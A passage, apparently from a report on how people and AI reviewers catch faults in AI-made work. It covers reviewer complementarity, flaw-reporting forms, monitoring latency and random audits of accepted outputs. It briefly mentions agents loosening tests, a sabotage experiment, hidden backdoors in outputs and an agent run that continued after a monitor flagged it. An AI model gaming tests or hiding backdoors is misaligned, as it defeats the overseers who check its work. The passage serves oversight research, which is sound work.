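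Recipients can catch more errors by using several different AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. The study did not measure false alarms, which would also increase with more systems.

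People seem to be better than AI at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of changes to files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of people's comments but 5.4% of comments by AI. Three AI reviewers given the same changes together raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The AI reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since some of those concerns probably depended on knowing what the project's members wanted. The results suggest a division of labour in which AI looks for errors in what is there, and people ask what is missing and whether the project needs the change.

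How the AI presents its findings also affects how reliably people check them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the cases it got wrong than they did without help. They showed no sign of this problem when it presented two answers with opposing verdicts.

A 2022 experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI flagged features of the case without recommending a response, people's decisions remained unbiased. An AI code reviewer might likewise do less harm by reporting that a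 change loosens a test than by declaring the change safe to merge.

The benefit of an AI reviewer also depends on whether people still read the work it doesn't flag. Suppose a person alone catches 40% of faults and an AI reviewer flags 50%, independently of the person. Together they catch 70% if the person acts on every flag and still reads everything else, but only 50% if the person stops reading unflagged work. If the person also heeds only 44% of the warnings, as developers did in Ye and colleagues' sabotage experiment, they catch 22%, which is worse than having no AI reviewer. They also catch fewer faults if the AI reviewer shares the agent's blind spots.

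### Making reports easier and getting someone to act

Reporting an AI system's flaw can take a lot of work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 4 and about 20 required fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that some of these systems existed. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company, because the companies seldom share reports.

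People who report flaws want a short form, but those who receive the reports need details such as the model's version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI offers a single form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the problem. It can send the report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. It accepts every kind of flaw, including ones that haven't yet harmed anyone, following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. Longpre and colleagues also want legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

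FLARE-AI's designers took advice from 49 experts, but they haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports. It will probably help researchers more than someone like the baker, who doesn't know an AI was involved. She would benefit more from a button on the invoice page that sends the invoice and the software's version to the company, if she agrees to share them.

Easier reporting also brings in more mistaken complaints. In the earlier illustration, 18 correct complaints came with 99 mistaken ones. If a reporting button doubled the correct complaints and tripled the mistaken ones, the developer would learn of 36 faults instead of 18, but the chance that a complaint was right would fall from 15% to 11%. The button would still be worth adding if the developer could read 333 complaints instead of 117.

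Inside companies, people often fix a fault without telling anyone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tracking near misses, which would include a loosened test that a reviewer caught and restored without reporting it. It also recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to act on their judgement. Someone whose manager resents delays has a good reason not to report a near miss, even if the form is short. Telling people what came of their reports should also help, since people who never hear back may reasonably conclude that nobody reads what they send.

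Passi and Singh advise organisations to decide in advance who may stop an agent, cancel its passwords, demand its records or refer a problem to someone senior, and to make this part of those people's jobs, with time set aside for it. Naming people is not enough if they have too much to read. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. They also suggest measuring how long it takes for an agent's action to be flagged, for the flag to reach a person, and for the problem then to be fixed. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

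### Auditing accepted work

None of these measures shows how many faults recipients still accept. To estimate that, a company can have experts closely examine a random sample of accepted outputs. Random selection avoids the main weakness of capture–recapture, because obvious faults are no more likely to be sampled than subtle ones.

Suppose recipients accept 10,000 outputs, and experts audit 200 of them and find 6 faulty. At that 3% rate, recipients probably accepted about 300 faulty outputs. Because the sample is small, the estimate has a wide 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure at least 95% of the time.

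| Outputs audited | Faulty outputs found | Estimated faults in 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 300 | 110 to 640 |
| 800 | 24 | 300 | 190 to 440 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 180 |

Auditing four times as many outputs roughly halves the width of the interval. At two hours each, 200 audits take 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person, and 800 take 40 weeks. The last row shows that relying on a clean audit is risky, since up to 180 faults could still have got through.

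The company can also use the audit to estimate the detection rate. If recipients had caught another 200 faulty outputs before acceptance, they would have caught 200 of about 500, or 40%. Given the audit's uncertainty, the rate could be anywhere from 24% to 65%, which is imprecise but would be enough to show that a claim of 90% was wrong.

The calculation assumes that the experts find every fault in the outputs they audit. If they find only 80%, the estimate should be 375 instead of 300. The company can plant faults in some outputs to measure what share the experts find. Some faults show up only in use, so auditing some outputs again after a few months may help, as hindsight did with ratings of the shopping assistant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track faults in random samples of their systems' research work, along with how serious each fault was, how long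 it took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. This would show whether reviewed work had fewer faults, although the comparison could understate the benefit of review if people choose to review the riskiest work.

An audit of this size is poor at finding very rare faults. If only one of the 10,000 outputs contains a hidden backdoor, the 200 that experts examine have a 2% chance of including it. Experts would have to audit 9,500 outputs for a 95% chance of including it, and even if they included it, they might overlook the backdoor. If the company is worried about a particular rare fault, it would do better to check every output that could contain it, such as every change to who can read customers' records.
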